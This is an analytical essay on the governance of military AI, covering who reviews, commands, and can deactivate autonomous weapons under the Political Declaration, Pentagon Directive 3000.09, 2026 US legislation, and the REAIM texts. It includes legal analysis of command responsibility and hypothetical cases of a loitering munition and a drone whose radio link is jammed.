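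### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about adopting AI faster across the military and the intelligence agencies and does not mention the senior review. The new directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing. Officials could therefore cite that policy to argue for either abolishing or keeping the two gates.

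In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned that an update that weakened the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by restricting US access to bases. He added that an adversary might deliberately provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz, who had been in charge of the 2023 update under President Biden, said he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, whatever the new text contained. His point is reasonable for weapons that fail, since no commander wants them, but it is less reassuring about weapons that work as designed and that a legal or policy official would have questioned.

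The 2023 text of the directive does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Defense Department official assured NOTUS that under the directive one "has always been in the loop". It defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how officials may approve them. The Congressional Research Service likewise notes that the human judgment the directive requires does not mean manual control of the weapon.

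No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it, since the duty to notify Congress does not extend to the public. The effect of the rewrite on the senior review is therefore unknown, and the 2023 version remains the latest public statement of the policy.

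Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been changing the organization around the review. In July 2026, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for uncrewed systems. In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that its planners want it to have its own acquisition powers. If Congress does not grant these, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to their memo.

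Both posts are probably senior enough for Paragraph C, but their holders are also responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly. The 2023 directive separates oversight from procurement to some extent, because it requires approval from the officials responsible for policy and for military advice as well as the one responsible for research or buying. Paragraph C has no such requirement, so the United States could replace the three approvals with supervision by a single procurement chief and still claim to follow the Declaration.

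### The bills of 2026

A directive is easy to change because the department that has to obey it also writes it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense act that would put the review into law. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would codify the existing process, add testing criteria and create a register of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons as much as practicable. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that the weapons work, but the Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funds by two thirds.

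The committee text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators, Coons and Reed (2026). The bill extends the directive's review to AI capabilities that are not weapons, which brings it nearer to the scope of Paragraph C, and starts the review earlier, before prototyping. It also comes close to defining a high-consequence system by setting out two risk levels. A weapon is in the upper level if its failure would pose a "moderate to high risk to human life or safety". Other AI is in the upper level if it uses certain protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the mission.

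The bill is weaker than the directive, though, on who reviews a system. Before development, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would review it alone. Before fielding, the same under secretary would review it again "in consultation with" the Vice Chairman, who would lose the power to block it. The under secretaries for policy and acquisition would no longer take part. The official who runs military research would therefore decide whether its products are fit for service. If the committee's version kept this arrangement, the law would guarantee a review but put one office in charge of it.

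The bill would also strengthen oversight in some ways. Verifications would expire after three years, and weapons that escaped review under the old exemptions would have to undergo it unless the bill also exempts them. The bill's only waiver for urgent military need is a temporary one for an updated legal review. However, the defense secretary could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, provided that no defense committee objected within 30 days.

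The House version, which its armed services committee approved on 5 June, leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang describes it as telling the Pentagon to update the directive while considering many of the same issues. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, attribute another Senate provision to Senator Mark Kelly. That provision concerns human authority over lethal force, so it deals with use rather than review. The defense act had not become law by early December 2026.

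### A loitering munition from laboratory to launch

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition, a small flying weapon that circles an area until it has a target and then dives into the target. The army wants it to have two modes. In the first, an operator watches the video and picks a tank. In the second, the munition searches an area the operator has marked on a map and attacks any armored vehicle it recognizes. The table covers the case where the 2023 directive still applies and nobody waives the review.

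| Stage | Paragraph C | US senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work and trial flights | Applies | None |
| Start of formal development | Applies | Three officials must approve |
| Fielding to a brigade | Applies | Three officials must approve |
| New software that adds new kinds of target | Applies | Both approvals again, if the change is substantial |
| Shipment of the brigade to a war zone | Applies only if "deployment" includes sending forces | None |
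| Permission to use the autonomous mode | Does not apply | None |
| Launch | Does not apply | None |

Engineers in the laboratory decide what the recognition software learns and from which pictures. Much of the munition's later behavior depends on these choices, which they make some time before the first gate in the American policy. Paragraph C covers this period if "development" has its ordinary meaning, so the international clause reaches further here than that policy, which probably inspired it.

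The program faces the first gate only because of the munition's second mode. If the army had asked only for a munition whose operator picks every target, the weapon would be semi-autonomous, and the program could skip both gates after recording why. The directive doesn't name the person who makes that determination, and the technology doesn't always settle it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out an entire attack by itself but whose maker has said that an operator must approve each target. An army could therefore buy a munition that can find and attack targets by itself, declare that it intends to use it only against targets an operator has selected, and field it without the three signatures. Paragraph C would still apply, because it covers high-consequence AI whether or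 not a weapon is autonomous.

It would also cover the software that helps the brigade find targets. A program that combines radar and drone footage and recommends a group of tanks as a target shapes the attack before anyone launches a munition, yet the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat such targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

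The brigade is now at the front, and a battalion commander wants to use the munition's autonomous mode to attack some tanks. Neither the directive nor Paragraph C specifies who must approve this. The directive requires anyone who authorizes the use of such a weapon to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. It also makes the combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of US forces in a region, responsible for using the weapon in the way the officials approved. But the army could require a general's approval for the autonomous mode or let the sergeant at the controls decide, and either choice would be compatible with both texts.

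The approvals do have one indirect effect at this stage, because commanders may not use an exempt weapon in a way that would have needed senior approval. Suppose the brigade has only the semi-autonomous version, and the operator selects a formation of tanks that scatters before the munition arrives, a situation Just Security describes with a swarm of drones. If the munition then searches for individual tanks, it is no longer clear that the operator selected them. The munition may have become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, which only three officials in Washington could have authorized, and they never reviewed it.

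## Human responsibility and the chain of command

Paragraph C covers only the stages before a system is used in battle. Other clauses go further. Under the opening paragraph of the Political Declaration, which addresses operations most directly, military use of AI "needs to be accountable", and this includes using it in operations "within a responsible human chain of command and control".

Commanders give the orders, and control is how they direct forces and find out what those forces have done. In the Declaration's title, "responsible" seems to mean something like careful, but in the phrase about the chain of command it more likely means answerable, as it does in the older treaties on command.

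The sentence has less force than its prominent position suggests, because it is in the introduction, whereas the endorsing states' firmest promise is to implement the lettered measures that follow. A government could argue that it had only agreed with a general statement. Few would make that argument, since every army has a chain of command and none is likely to say that its AI operates outside it. The reference to the chain of command also covers only "military operations", so recruitment software, for example, has to be accountable in some way, but not necessarily through a commander.

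### A phrase from Geneva

The February text, as quoted by Inside Unmanned Systems, already contained the phrase. Its drafters almost certainly took it from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the treaty's parties agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, then endorsed all eleven that November. The eleventh concerned interaction between humans and machines, so the wording on command dates from 2018.

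The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy calls for military AI to be used within a "responsible human chain of command and control". Nearly the same phrase appears in principle (d) of the guiding principles that the 2019 Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) annexed to its final report. Under that principle, states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using emerging weapons, including by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control". Both texts treat the chain of command as one means of securing accountability.

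The Geneva principle covers only weapons, but at all three stages from development to use, while the Declaration's sentence covers only the use of military AI, but of every kind. China and Russia took part in the 2019 Geneva meeting but are not among the Declaration's reported endorsers. The idea of a responsible human chain of command therefore has wider backing than the American text that repeats it. However, the Geneva principles, like the Declaration, are not a treaty, and states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

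Principle (b) is the source of another common formula, that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Article 36 (2019), a British organization named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, thought this worth affirming but believed people should take it for granted. It complained that commentators, including some opponents of autonomous weapons, kept attributing human duties to machines. Its example was the argument that such weapons will be unable to apply the rules on proportionality, which forbid attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Those rules bind the people who plan and launch attacks, so the useful question is whether these people can still follow the rules when they rely on such a weapon.

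France (2021) read principles (b) and (d) together as requiring states to maintain "a chain of responsibility, command and internal control". France (2024) used the chain of command to divide autonomous lethal weapons into two groups. "Fully" autonomous weapons operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, whereas "partially" autonomous ones carry out functions that commanders assign to them. The first group may be almost empty, because an army that buys a weapon, issues it to a unit and orders its launch has involved its chain of command at every step, even if nobody can influence the weapon afterwards.

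### The law of responsible command

The idea that a commander answers for an armed force is much older than AI. The Hague Regulations, annexed to the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), give the rights and duties of lawful fighters to armies and to militias and volunteer corps that meet four conditions. The first is to be "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates". The others are to have a recognizable emblem, carry arms openly and respect the laws of war.

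In 1946 the US Supreme Court explained why the first condition matters in the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces part of the judgment in *United States, In re Yamashita*. The court reasoned that the law of war relies on commanders to prevent violations by controlling their forces, and it cited the Hague condition as proof. It said that if an invading general could neglect this task without being punished, the law would largely fail to protect civilians and prisoners.

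*Additional Protocol I of 1977* included the same idea in its definition of armed forces. Under Article 43, a party's armed forces consist of all organized forces, groups and units "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". The command is therefore accountable to the state or other party it fights for, and this covers the behavior of everyone below it. The forces must also have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict. These rules apply even if the enemy does not recognize the party's government.

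Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, as published in the ICRC's treaty database, superiors may face penal or disciplinary responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to conclude it, and did not take all feasible measures within their power. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* summarizes Article 87 as requiring commanders to prevent grave breaches and, where necessary, suppress them and report them to the authorities. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it did ratify the 1907 Hague Convention. The ICRC regards superiors' responsibility for their subordinates' war crimes as customary law in both international and civil wars.

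These provisions do not specify a rank, office or procedure of appointment. The ICRC applies the word "commander" to military superiors "whether officially appointed or effectively acting as commanders", from strategic leaders down to a corporal with a handful of soldiers. In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, a UN tribunal also based command responsibility on "the power of the superior to control the acts of his subordinates" rather than on titles, in a passage quoted by the Case Matrix Network, which collects material on international criminal law. The law imposes duties on whoever commands, but lets each state choose whether to entrust its forces to a president, a general or a council of ministers.

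This scheme is hard to apply to military AI because Article 86 concerns a breach by a subordinate. Software is not a subordinate in this sense, since the law places no duties on it. Suppose a targeting program mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher and a gun crew fires in good faith. The crew may have committed no crime, so there may be no crime that the colonel failed to prevent. A prosecutor would have to examine the colonel's own conduct, such as whether the colonel kept the program in service after reports of similar mistakes.

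States at the 2019 Geneva talks disagreed about whether autonomy could create an "accountability gap", in which a weapon causes unlawful harm but nobody can properly answer for it, according to the chair's summary (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2019). Principle (b) rules out blaming the machine, but it does not settle that dispute, because a court would still need evidence against a particular person.

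### From The Hague to A Coruña

In paragraph 6 of REAIM's Call to Action, the endorsers note that AI can "shape and impact decision making" before promising to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. AI's influence is therefore no excuse. An officer who approves a strike on a program's advice has still made the decision, however persuasive the advice was. In paragraph 11, the endorsers acknowledge that the "distributed nature of military decision making" complicates responsibility. An analyst, a programmer and two staff officers may all have contributed to what the officer approved.

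Paragraph 12 of the Call to Action stresses the importance of human oversight of the use of AI systems. Paragraph C of the Political Declaration omits the use stage, but the overseer in paragraph 12 can be any human and need not be senior. The endorsers add that one should bear in mind "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This could support stricter rules, since an operator with four seconds per target can hardly exercise oversight. But a government could also cite it to explain why its operators had exercised so little oversight.

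Paragraph 9(c) of REAIM's Blueprint widened the principle by stating that humans remain responsible and accountable for the "effects" of AI applications as well as their use. That makes it harder for a commander to accept responsibility for switching a system on but deny responsibility for what it did next. The paragraph also takes the idea from Geneva that responsibility can never pass to machines and applies it to military AI in general, not just weapons.

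Paragraph 9(e) of the Blueprint calls for "appropriate human involvement" in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including measures relating to human judgment and control over the use of force. This is the closest that the Blueprint comes to requiring human control of weapons in general, but the wording is cautious. Measures relating to control could include a training course as well as a button that lets an operator call off an attack. The paragraph does not specify how many people must be involved or at what rank, and it does not address who is accountable afterwards. Paragraph 10 mentions clear accountability frameworks and robust national oversight mechanisms, but only as subjects for further discussion.

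REAIM's Pathways is more precise about who is responsible and for what. Paragraph 10 names both states and individuals, and covers omissions as well as actions. A commander who ignored a warning about faulty software would therefore bear some responsibility, much as a superior would under Article 86. The same paragraph calls for avoiding "accountability gaps", though the endorsers did not explain how to do so. By calling for this, they accepted that such gaps could arise, a point on which states had disagreed in Geneva seven years earlier.

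Under paragraph 12 of the Pathways, decision-support software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Accountability is as pressing an issue for this software as it is for autonomous weapons. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper supporting a Canadian-led working group on the Political Declaration, examines both, with particular attention to targeting. The appropriate degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances, as it already did under the Geneva principle added in 2019. The Pathways adds human factors, including training and fatigue, to the list of circumstances, so an arrangement that is appropriate at the start of a shift may not be appropriate twelve hours later.

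The Pathways is also the first REAIM text to mention the chain of command, briefly in paragraph 13's clause on training and more fully in paragraph 20. Under paragraph 20, stakeholders should "encourage the delineation of clear chains of command and control" so that individuals are responsible for operations with AI and for relevant functions across a system's life. This goes beyond the Political Declaration because the chain has to be clear, so an army should be able to identify the responsible people before something goes wrong. The chain also extends to functions outside operations, which could include approving a software update. The paragraph suggests digital forensics, documentation and after-action reviews to help investigators after an incident. Under paragraph 19, states and others should build accountability into doctrine, procedures, rules of engagement and even interface design.

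The paragraph does not specify how the chain of command should be organized. One army could send all decisions about AI-enabled strikes through a single headquarters, and another could leave them to company commanders in the field. Either chain would be clear if the orders were clear. The responsible-AI officer in paragraph 21 would not change this, because that paragraph gives the officer no authority over operations.

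### Judgment and training in Paragraphs E and G

In the February text of the Political Declaration, as reproduced by Inside Unmanned Systems, the clause on care read "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". By November, the Declaration no longer included it, and paragraph E now requires only that relevant personnel exercise "appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI.

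Steene and Jenks do not explain the deletion. The phrase may not have suited the Declaration's scope. The directive applies it to the use of force, where the need for human judgment is clear, but the February clause applied it to all military AI, including payroll software. The drafters could have solved that problem by limiting the clause to force, but they did not. As a result, no lettered measure in the November text expressly requires human judgment over the use of force.

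The remaining wording is fairly flexible. Steene and Jenks explain that the word "relevant" is included because different people develop, deploy and use a system. They add that appropriate care in armed conflict would include obeying the law. For the earlier stages, they quote a 2022 Pentagon strategy that describes care as considering risks from the outset and reducing unintended consequences, while letting AI development proceed at the pace the department needs. By that description, an official can weigh speed against caution and still exercise appropriate care.

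Paragraph G of the Political Declaration is more demanding. It says states should ensure that people who "use or approve the use" of military AI have enough training to understand what the systems can and cannot do. The training should enable them to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. An officer who has checked forty recommendations and found them all correct may well approve the forty-first without looking at it. The November redraft strengthened this clause by adding the reference to automation bias, but it weakened the clause on care.

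The Declaration therefore retains human judgment as the purpose of training. It requires training that makes good judgment possible, which is a little weaker than Steene and Jenks's reading that operators and commanders themselves "must make" such judgments. The corresponding clause in the Pathways, paragraph 13, is broader in one respect, since it covers operators and everyone "in the chain of command", including superiors who never approve a particular use. It also calls for a period of familiarization before operations begin.

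### Does responsibility determine who gives the order?

All of these clauses presuppose that a human can answer for what military AI does. One might infer that they also determine who may order its use. An artillery brigade using a program to find targets in drone footage could test this by organizing its strikes in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who answers first for a strike | Compatible with the clauses? |
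|---|---|---|
| A general approves every strike | The general | Yes |
| A lieutenant in each battery approves its strikes | The lieutenant | Yes |
| A colonel chooses an area and a time, and the program then aims and fires the guns | The colonel | Disputed |
| The program aims and fires the guns, and the army names a records clerk as responsible | On paper, the clerk | No |

The fourth arrangement fails because the clerk controls nothing. The Čelebići judges reasoned that responsibility depends on the power to control, so a state cannot create a responsible chain of command just by writing a name on a form. To that extent, the rule on responsibility limits who can be in charge. It also excludes a program that gives orders with no human commander behind it.

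The third arrangement is harder to assess. The colonel has made a judgment, but perhaps hours before the guns fire and without seeing any of the targets. One view in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts was that human judgment must be close in time to an attack to be meaningful. If states adopted that view, a minister who had approved a category of targets months earlier would no longer count as the human decision-maker, and authority would have to move toward people near the fighting. None of the four texts contains such a rule, so whether the colonel's earlier judgment is enough depends on what a government considers appropriate.

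No clause specifies whether a general or a lieutenant should approve a strike. The choice could matter in practice, because a general may have a lawyer in the room and an hour to think, while a lieutenant under fire may have a minute. Paragraph G requires that either of them be trained, and a general who has never seen the program should not be approving its strikes. But this requirement concerns competence, not rank, and the state decides whom to train.

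A person can be legally responsible for an act they had no authority to carry out, so the clauses do not necessarily point to the person with formal authority. A lieutenant who fires without the general's required approval has broken the army's rules but is still responsible for the strike. The ICRC's definition also includes people who command in practice without an appointment, which matters greatly when command is in dispute. Under Article 86, a subordinate's guilt does not absolve the superiors, so the lieutenant, the colonel and the general might all be responsible for one unlawful strike that only one of them ordered.

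National law usually supplies what the international texts omit. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* accepts partially autonomous weapons provided that humans remain in command. It ties this condition to continuity in the chain of command and to the constitutional principle of freedom of action in deploying the armed forces. A country with a different constitution could put someone else at the top of the chain and still comply with all four texts.

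States have sometimes agreed on rules that identify who may give an order and who answers for it. Under the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land*, an occupying army may collect money from the population only under a written order and on the responsibility of a commander-in-chief. It may requisition goods or services only on the authority of the commander in the locality. The four texts on military AI contain no comparable rule for opening fire.

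## Safeguards for deactivating systems

Paragraph J, the last measure in the November text of the Political Declaration, is its only clause about switching a system off. Under it, states should implement "appropriate safeguards" against failures in military AI. Its examples are being able to spot unintended consequences and avoid them, and being able to respond when systems "demonstrate unintended behavior". Disengaging or deactivating the system is only an example of how to respond, so a state has promised appropriate safeguards but not specifically the ability to switch a system off.

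The Declaration does not define "disengage" or "deactivate". Deactivating a machine means switching it off, whereas a driver who disengages cruise control takes over the speed while the car keeps moving. With a weapon, disengaging could also mean breaking off an attack. The difference matters because switching off an aircraft in flight will make it crash.

### From the Pentagon's principle to Paragraph J

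The wording goes back to five ethical principles for AI that the US defense secretary adopted in February 2020 and that the Department of Defense reprints in its directive on autonomous weapons. Under the fifth, "Governable", the department will design and engineer AI to fulfill its intended functions, with the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and "the ability to disengage or ...". The February 2023 text of the Declaration, as Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced it, repeated the deactivation phrase word for word. The Declaration put the part about intended functions in a separate guideline, now Paragraph H.

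NATO adopted a similar principle, "governability", in its AI strategy of October 2021. It shares the phrase "detect and avoid unintended consequences", but it mentions disengagement and deactivation only as examples of steps to take when a system misbehaves. The November text does the same, so its drafters probably borrowed from NATO. They seem to have borrowed the clause on bias too, replacing the Pentagon's "deliberate steps" in the February text with "proactive steps", the wording of the NATO principle that Steene and Jenks quote. The United States was looking for endorsers at the time, and its allies had already accepted the NATO wording.

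| Element | February text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| What states should do | "design and engineer" AI with two abilities, and add other safeguards | implement "appropriate safeguards" |
| Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences | Required | An example |
| Ability to disengage or deactivate | Required | An example |
| Failures that the safeguards address | "serious failures" | "failures" |
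| Where safeguards may come from | Other military systems and civilian AI | Not specified |

Under the November text, a state may field a system that nobody can switch off, provided that its other safeguards are appropriate. The February text did not allow this. For example, a missile that uses AI to recognize ships might have no radio link, so nobody could call it back during its forty-second flight. To follow the February text, its makers would have had to build in some way of breaking off the attack, such as software that steers the missile into the sea if it finds no match. Under the November text, the navy could leave out both that software and any ability of the missile to detect its own mistakes, and rely on thorough testing and a rule against firing near shipping lanes.

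The redraft is stricter in one respect. In the February version, the other safeguards that states were to implement alongside the two abilities only had to address "serious failures". The redraft drops the word "serious", so minor failures now count too.

Paragraph I, on testing, changed in a similar way. The February text called for a monitoring process to check that self-learning systems had not lost critical safety features. Under the November text, monitoring is one possible method, but states should "ensure" that those features have not degraded. If a system has an off-switch, this presumably means the switch must still work after the software has updated itself. Paragraph J, by contrast, only requires states to "mitigate risks", which almost any safeguard does to some extent.

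The State Department's summary, which Steene and Jenks quote, is closer to the February text. It describes high-consequence applications as "capable of being deactivated if they demonstrate unintended behavior". Someone who read only the summary would conclude that every dangerous system needs an off-switch, and might also conclude that the clause covers only dangerous systems. But Steene and Jenks stress that Paragraph J applies to "any and all" military AI.

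### Unintended by whom?

Paragraph J does not specify whose intentions determine whether a system's behavior is "unintended". Paragraph H refers to "intended functions", which suggests the designers' intentions, but the Pentagon's directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage.

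Designers' and commanders' intentions can differ. Suppose engineers program a surveillance drone to follow any truck it finds until the truck stops. One truck drives into a neutral country, and the drone follows it across the border. The drone passes the designers' test because it has done what its engineers intended, but its commander never meant to violate anyone's airspace. A government that took the clause seriously would count the incident as unintended behavior, since the safeguards are meant to reduce harm from failures and a diplomatic crisis is harm, but the wording would support a government that disagreed.

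Steene and Jenks note that lawful conduct can have unintended consequences, so a state cannot dismiss an incident just because nobody broke the law. A system that correctly carries out an unlawful order is more troubling, because it is behaving as intended.

The system must also "demonstrate" the behavior, so somebody or something has to notice it. This is easy when a gun turns toward its own troops, but much harder when a program that ranks possible targets has given slightly too much weight to vehicles near mosques for six months. Each recommendation may look reasonable, so the operator may see no reason to switch the program off. The clause's other example, the ability to detect unintended consequences, is more useful here. For weapons that need senior review, the directive goes further and requires officials to verify before fielding that a monitoring regime will detect changes in data,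 use or surroundings that could contribute to failures.

### Who stops a system, and how fast

Paragraph J does not specify who may switch a system off. It could be the operator, the operator's commander or a technician at headquarters. The senior officials mentioned in Paragraph C need not be involved, and for most weapons they would be too far away to help.

An army might let any soldier stop a system that only a colonel may start, much as any factory worker may press an emergency stop. This makes sense when stopping is always the safer choice, but if a nervous private switches off an air-defense gun during a missile attack, people on the base may die. An army could therefore let only officers deactivate a system, which would also be compatible with the clause. The clause's wording would also allow a foreign manufacturer to hold the only means of deactivation, although a government could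 hardly call this appropriate for a weapon it depended on in war.

An enemy may try to use a system's off-switch. The directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to what could happen if "unauthorized parties" interfered with the weapon. Paragraph J of the Declaration does not mention this problem, though Paragraph I requires testing of a system's security.

A safeguard can deactivate a system without a human decision. Steene and Jenks give the example of AI that monitors a space-launch vehicle and makes it self-destruct, which they say reacts much faster than people who watch the flight and start the self-destruct sequence by hand. If an officer takes five seconds to decide, a rocket moving at two kilometers per second travels ten kilometers in that time, so requiring a human decision would make people on the ground less safe. However, if the armed forces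 operate the rocket, the self-destruct software is also military AI, and Paragraph J applies to it too. A false alarm that destroyed a healthy rocket would be unintended behavior by the safeguard.

There is no time limit for deactivation either, but Steene and Jenks's scale, on which worse consequences call for stricter safeguards, suggests that systems whose failure could do more harm should be stopped faster. A payroll software error can wait a few days, but a gun firing at the wrong target has to stop almost immediately. The scale depends on how bad a failure could be, and Steene and Jenks do not discuss how likely it is. Read literally, this means a government could not justify weak safeguards on a very dangerous system by arguing that it would probably never fail.

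The Pentagon's directive accepts more of a trade-off. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. For operator-supervised weapons, it comes close to setting a standard for speed, though it defines the limit by damage rather than time. Operators must be able to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon that can destroy a column of vehicles before its operator has understood the screen is not operator-supervised in the directive's sense, even if it has a stop control, and it does not qualify for the exemptions from senior review that depend on supervision.

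### Ending an engagement under Directive 3000.09

The directive also requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the period and area that the commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant limits. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

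If an operator gives a loitering munition twenty minutes to find a tank in a marked valley and it finds none, the munition has still worked as intended, so nothing in Paragraph J would call for deactivation. Under the directive, it must stop searching or request more time from the operator. The American rule is therefore easier to test than the international clause. Engineers can check whether a munition stops at a set limit, but to test the clause they would first have to agree on what counts as unintended behavior. The rule does not settle what happens to a munition after it stops searching, when it still carries explosives and must come down.

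The rule covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from the senior review. The deputy secretary's waiver for urgent need covers only the review and its criteria, not this design rule. The directive separately requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". Under that wording, an operator could turn off automatic targeting, for example, while the rest of the weapon kept running.

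In other respects the American directive is much narrower than Paragraph J. It excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. A cyber program that spread beyond its intended network would come under Paragraph J but not under the directive's rule on ending engagements.

The Congressional Research Service still quoted this rule as current policy in March 2026, but it is unknown whether the rule survives President Trump's rewrite of the directive. Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth what would offset the risks if a revision curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force. Dropping the option of asking the operator would curtail that ability, but it would not necessarily put the United States in breach of Paragraph J, since the Pentagon could point to other safeguards.

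### Malfunctions and decommissioning in the REAIM texts

Paragraph 9(d) of the REAIM Blueprint is its closest equivalent to Paragraph J. It calls for "appropriate safeguards to reduce the risks of malfunctions or unintended consequences", including those that result from bias. The aim is almost the same, but the Blueprint does not give deactivation even as an example of a safeguard. An army could therefore say that it had established safeguards if it had cleaned up its training data and tested the system, even if nobody could stop the system once it was running.

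Two other passages in the Blueprint mention control and monitoring, but neither provides a safeguard for deactivating systems. The "robust control and security measures" in paragraph 6 are meant to keep harmful AI away from irresponsible actors, not to control a malfunctioning system. Paragraph 10 includes continuous monitoring only as one of the topics for later talks, and the Blueprint has no provision for what should happen if monitoring reveals a malfunction.

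REAIM's Pathways takes the dangers more seriously. Its opening paragraph lists "loss of control" among the risks of military AI, and paragraph 14 mentions "unanticipated, emergent behaviours". In paragraph 11, the endorsers anticipate artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would match or far exceed human abilities in every area. They warn that such advances may outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe. Oddly, the document contains no measure for stopping a system, and the word "safeguards" does not appear in it.

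The measures it does contain apply either before anyone uses the system, as with risk assessment and testing, or after the damage, as with incident reports and investigations. Paragraph 9 mentions decommissioning, which might include an army retiring a faulty system early, but the process could take months. Paragraph 23(d) suggests crisis-communication arrangements between states. These would let one government warn another that it had lost control of a drone, but would not help either government stop the drone.

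States that have endorsed only REAIM texts, as China did in 2023, have made no express commitment there to being able to switch their systems off. The Call to Action stresses human oversight, and the two later texts call for appropriate human involvement. These terms can fairly be read to imply a power to intervene, since oversight means little if the overseer can only watch. But a government could reject that reading without contradicting any sentence in the three documents.

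### A drone with a jammed radio link

An army sends an armed drone thirty kilometers behind enemy lines to look for rocket launchers. An operator watches the video and selects the targets. Halfway through the mission, the enemy jams the radio link.

A drone that loses its link to its operator and keeps flying as designed has not shown unintended behavior, but the operator can no longer view its sensor feed or switch it off. Paragraph J of the Declaration still applies, because its safeguards cover "failures" in general. The Declaration does not define that word, but the Pentagon's 2023 directive does, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. The directive has no separate rule for a lost link. The designers have to decide before takeoff what the drone will do if the link is lost.

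| Programmed response | Main danger | Does it satisfy Paragraph J? |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone gets lost if the enemy also jams satellite navigation | Yes, if it can navigate without satellites |
| Loiter until the link returns | The fuel runs out first | Yes, with a time limit and a plan for what follows |
| Land at once | The drone comes down on people, or the enemy captures it | Usually, if it can choose open ground |
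| Continue, but only take photographs | The drone strays, and nobody can correct it | Probably |
| Continue, and attack a target the operator had selected | Civilians have arrived since | Arguable |
| Continue, and select new targets | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack | Only with stringent safeguards on board |

Returning, loitering and landing all keep the drone from using force unsupervised, provided that its weapons stay locked. Loitering best preserves the operator's choice to resume or cancel the mission once the link is back. But it also keeps an armed aircraft over enemy territory for as long as the jamming lasts, so the drone needs a second response for when fuel runs low. Landing is the closest to deactivation, but switching off is not always the safest response, because a drone over a town should keep flying.

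Continuing to the selected target is harder to judge. A missile without a radio link does much the same, and few governments would consider every such missile a breach. But a thirty-minute flight is riskier than a thirty-second one, because a bus may have stopped beside a launcher that was on an empty road when the operator selected it. On Steene and Jenks's scale, the possible deaths call for a strong safeguard, such as a short time limit after which the drone abandons the attack. The directive would similarly require the drone to end the engagement if it could no longer attack within the time and area the operator had intended, because jamming rules out the alternative of checking with the operator.

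A drone that goes on to select new targets is an autonomous weapon under the directive and needs the senior review unless an exemption applies. Paragraph J does not prohibit such a drone. A government could argue that a small search area without civilians, an early cutoff and software that breaks off doubtful attacks were, together, appropriate safeguards. That software might even have satisfied the February text, which required an ability to disengage but did not require a human to do the disengaging.

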